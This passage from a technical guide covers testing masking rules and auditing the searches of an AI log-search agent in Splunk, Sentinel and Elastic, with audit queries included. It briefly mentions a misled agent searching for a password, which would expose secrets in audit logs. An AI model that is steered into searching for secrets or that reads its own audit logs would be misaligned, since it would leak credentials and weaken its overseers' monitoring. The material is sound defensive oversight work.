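The readable record is essential because a misspelled index name would also return nothing, making every restriction seem to work. The administrator should create the failed sign-in on the real sign-in page so that it passes through the same masking rules as R2. In Sentinel, the table describes what the program should return. The administrator should also query directly with the identity. In those results, `walnut-test-2` will appear in clear text but the other two words should not, even when the query starts from the server instead of the workspace.

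These tests are worth repeating after every change to a role, masking rule or software version, including Sentinel's switch to Unified RBAC.

### Reviewing what the agent searched for

In Splunk, an administrator can list the agent's searches with a query like this:

```
index=_audit action=search info=granted user=signin-agent
| table _time, search
```

The account exists only for the agent, so a search run under it without the MCP server label that Radidiya describes suggests that somebody is using the account's credentials directly.

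In Sentinel, the administrator must first turn on query auditing in the workspace's diagnostic settings. This query then lists what the program ran:

```
LAQueryLogs
| where TimeGenerated > ago(1d)
| where AADClientId == "ID-OF-THE-PROGRAM"
| project TimeGenerated, QueryText, ResponseRowCount, ConditionalDataAccess
```

If Microsoft's `ConditionalDataAccess` column shows that no condition applied, the identity probably has a second, broader role. The query text should also match one of the fixed queries. Any other query means someone has changed the program or is using its identity elsewhere.

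Elastic's audit log is off by default on self-managed installations. Once an administrator turns it on, it can show which API key made a request and which indices the request covered. It includes the request body, which contains the query, only if the administrator enables that separately.

Query text can contain secrets. If a misled agent searches for the password `Copper-Lantern-58`, the audit log records it, so the agent must not be able to read that log, and few people should have access to it.

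The same logs also show whether the scope is too narrow. If 30 of the last 200 investigations ended with a request for process records, the team could add a fixed query that returns the user, host, program and account but not the command line. If nobody has needed the location field for three months, the team can remove it.
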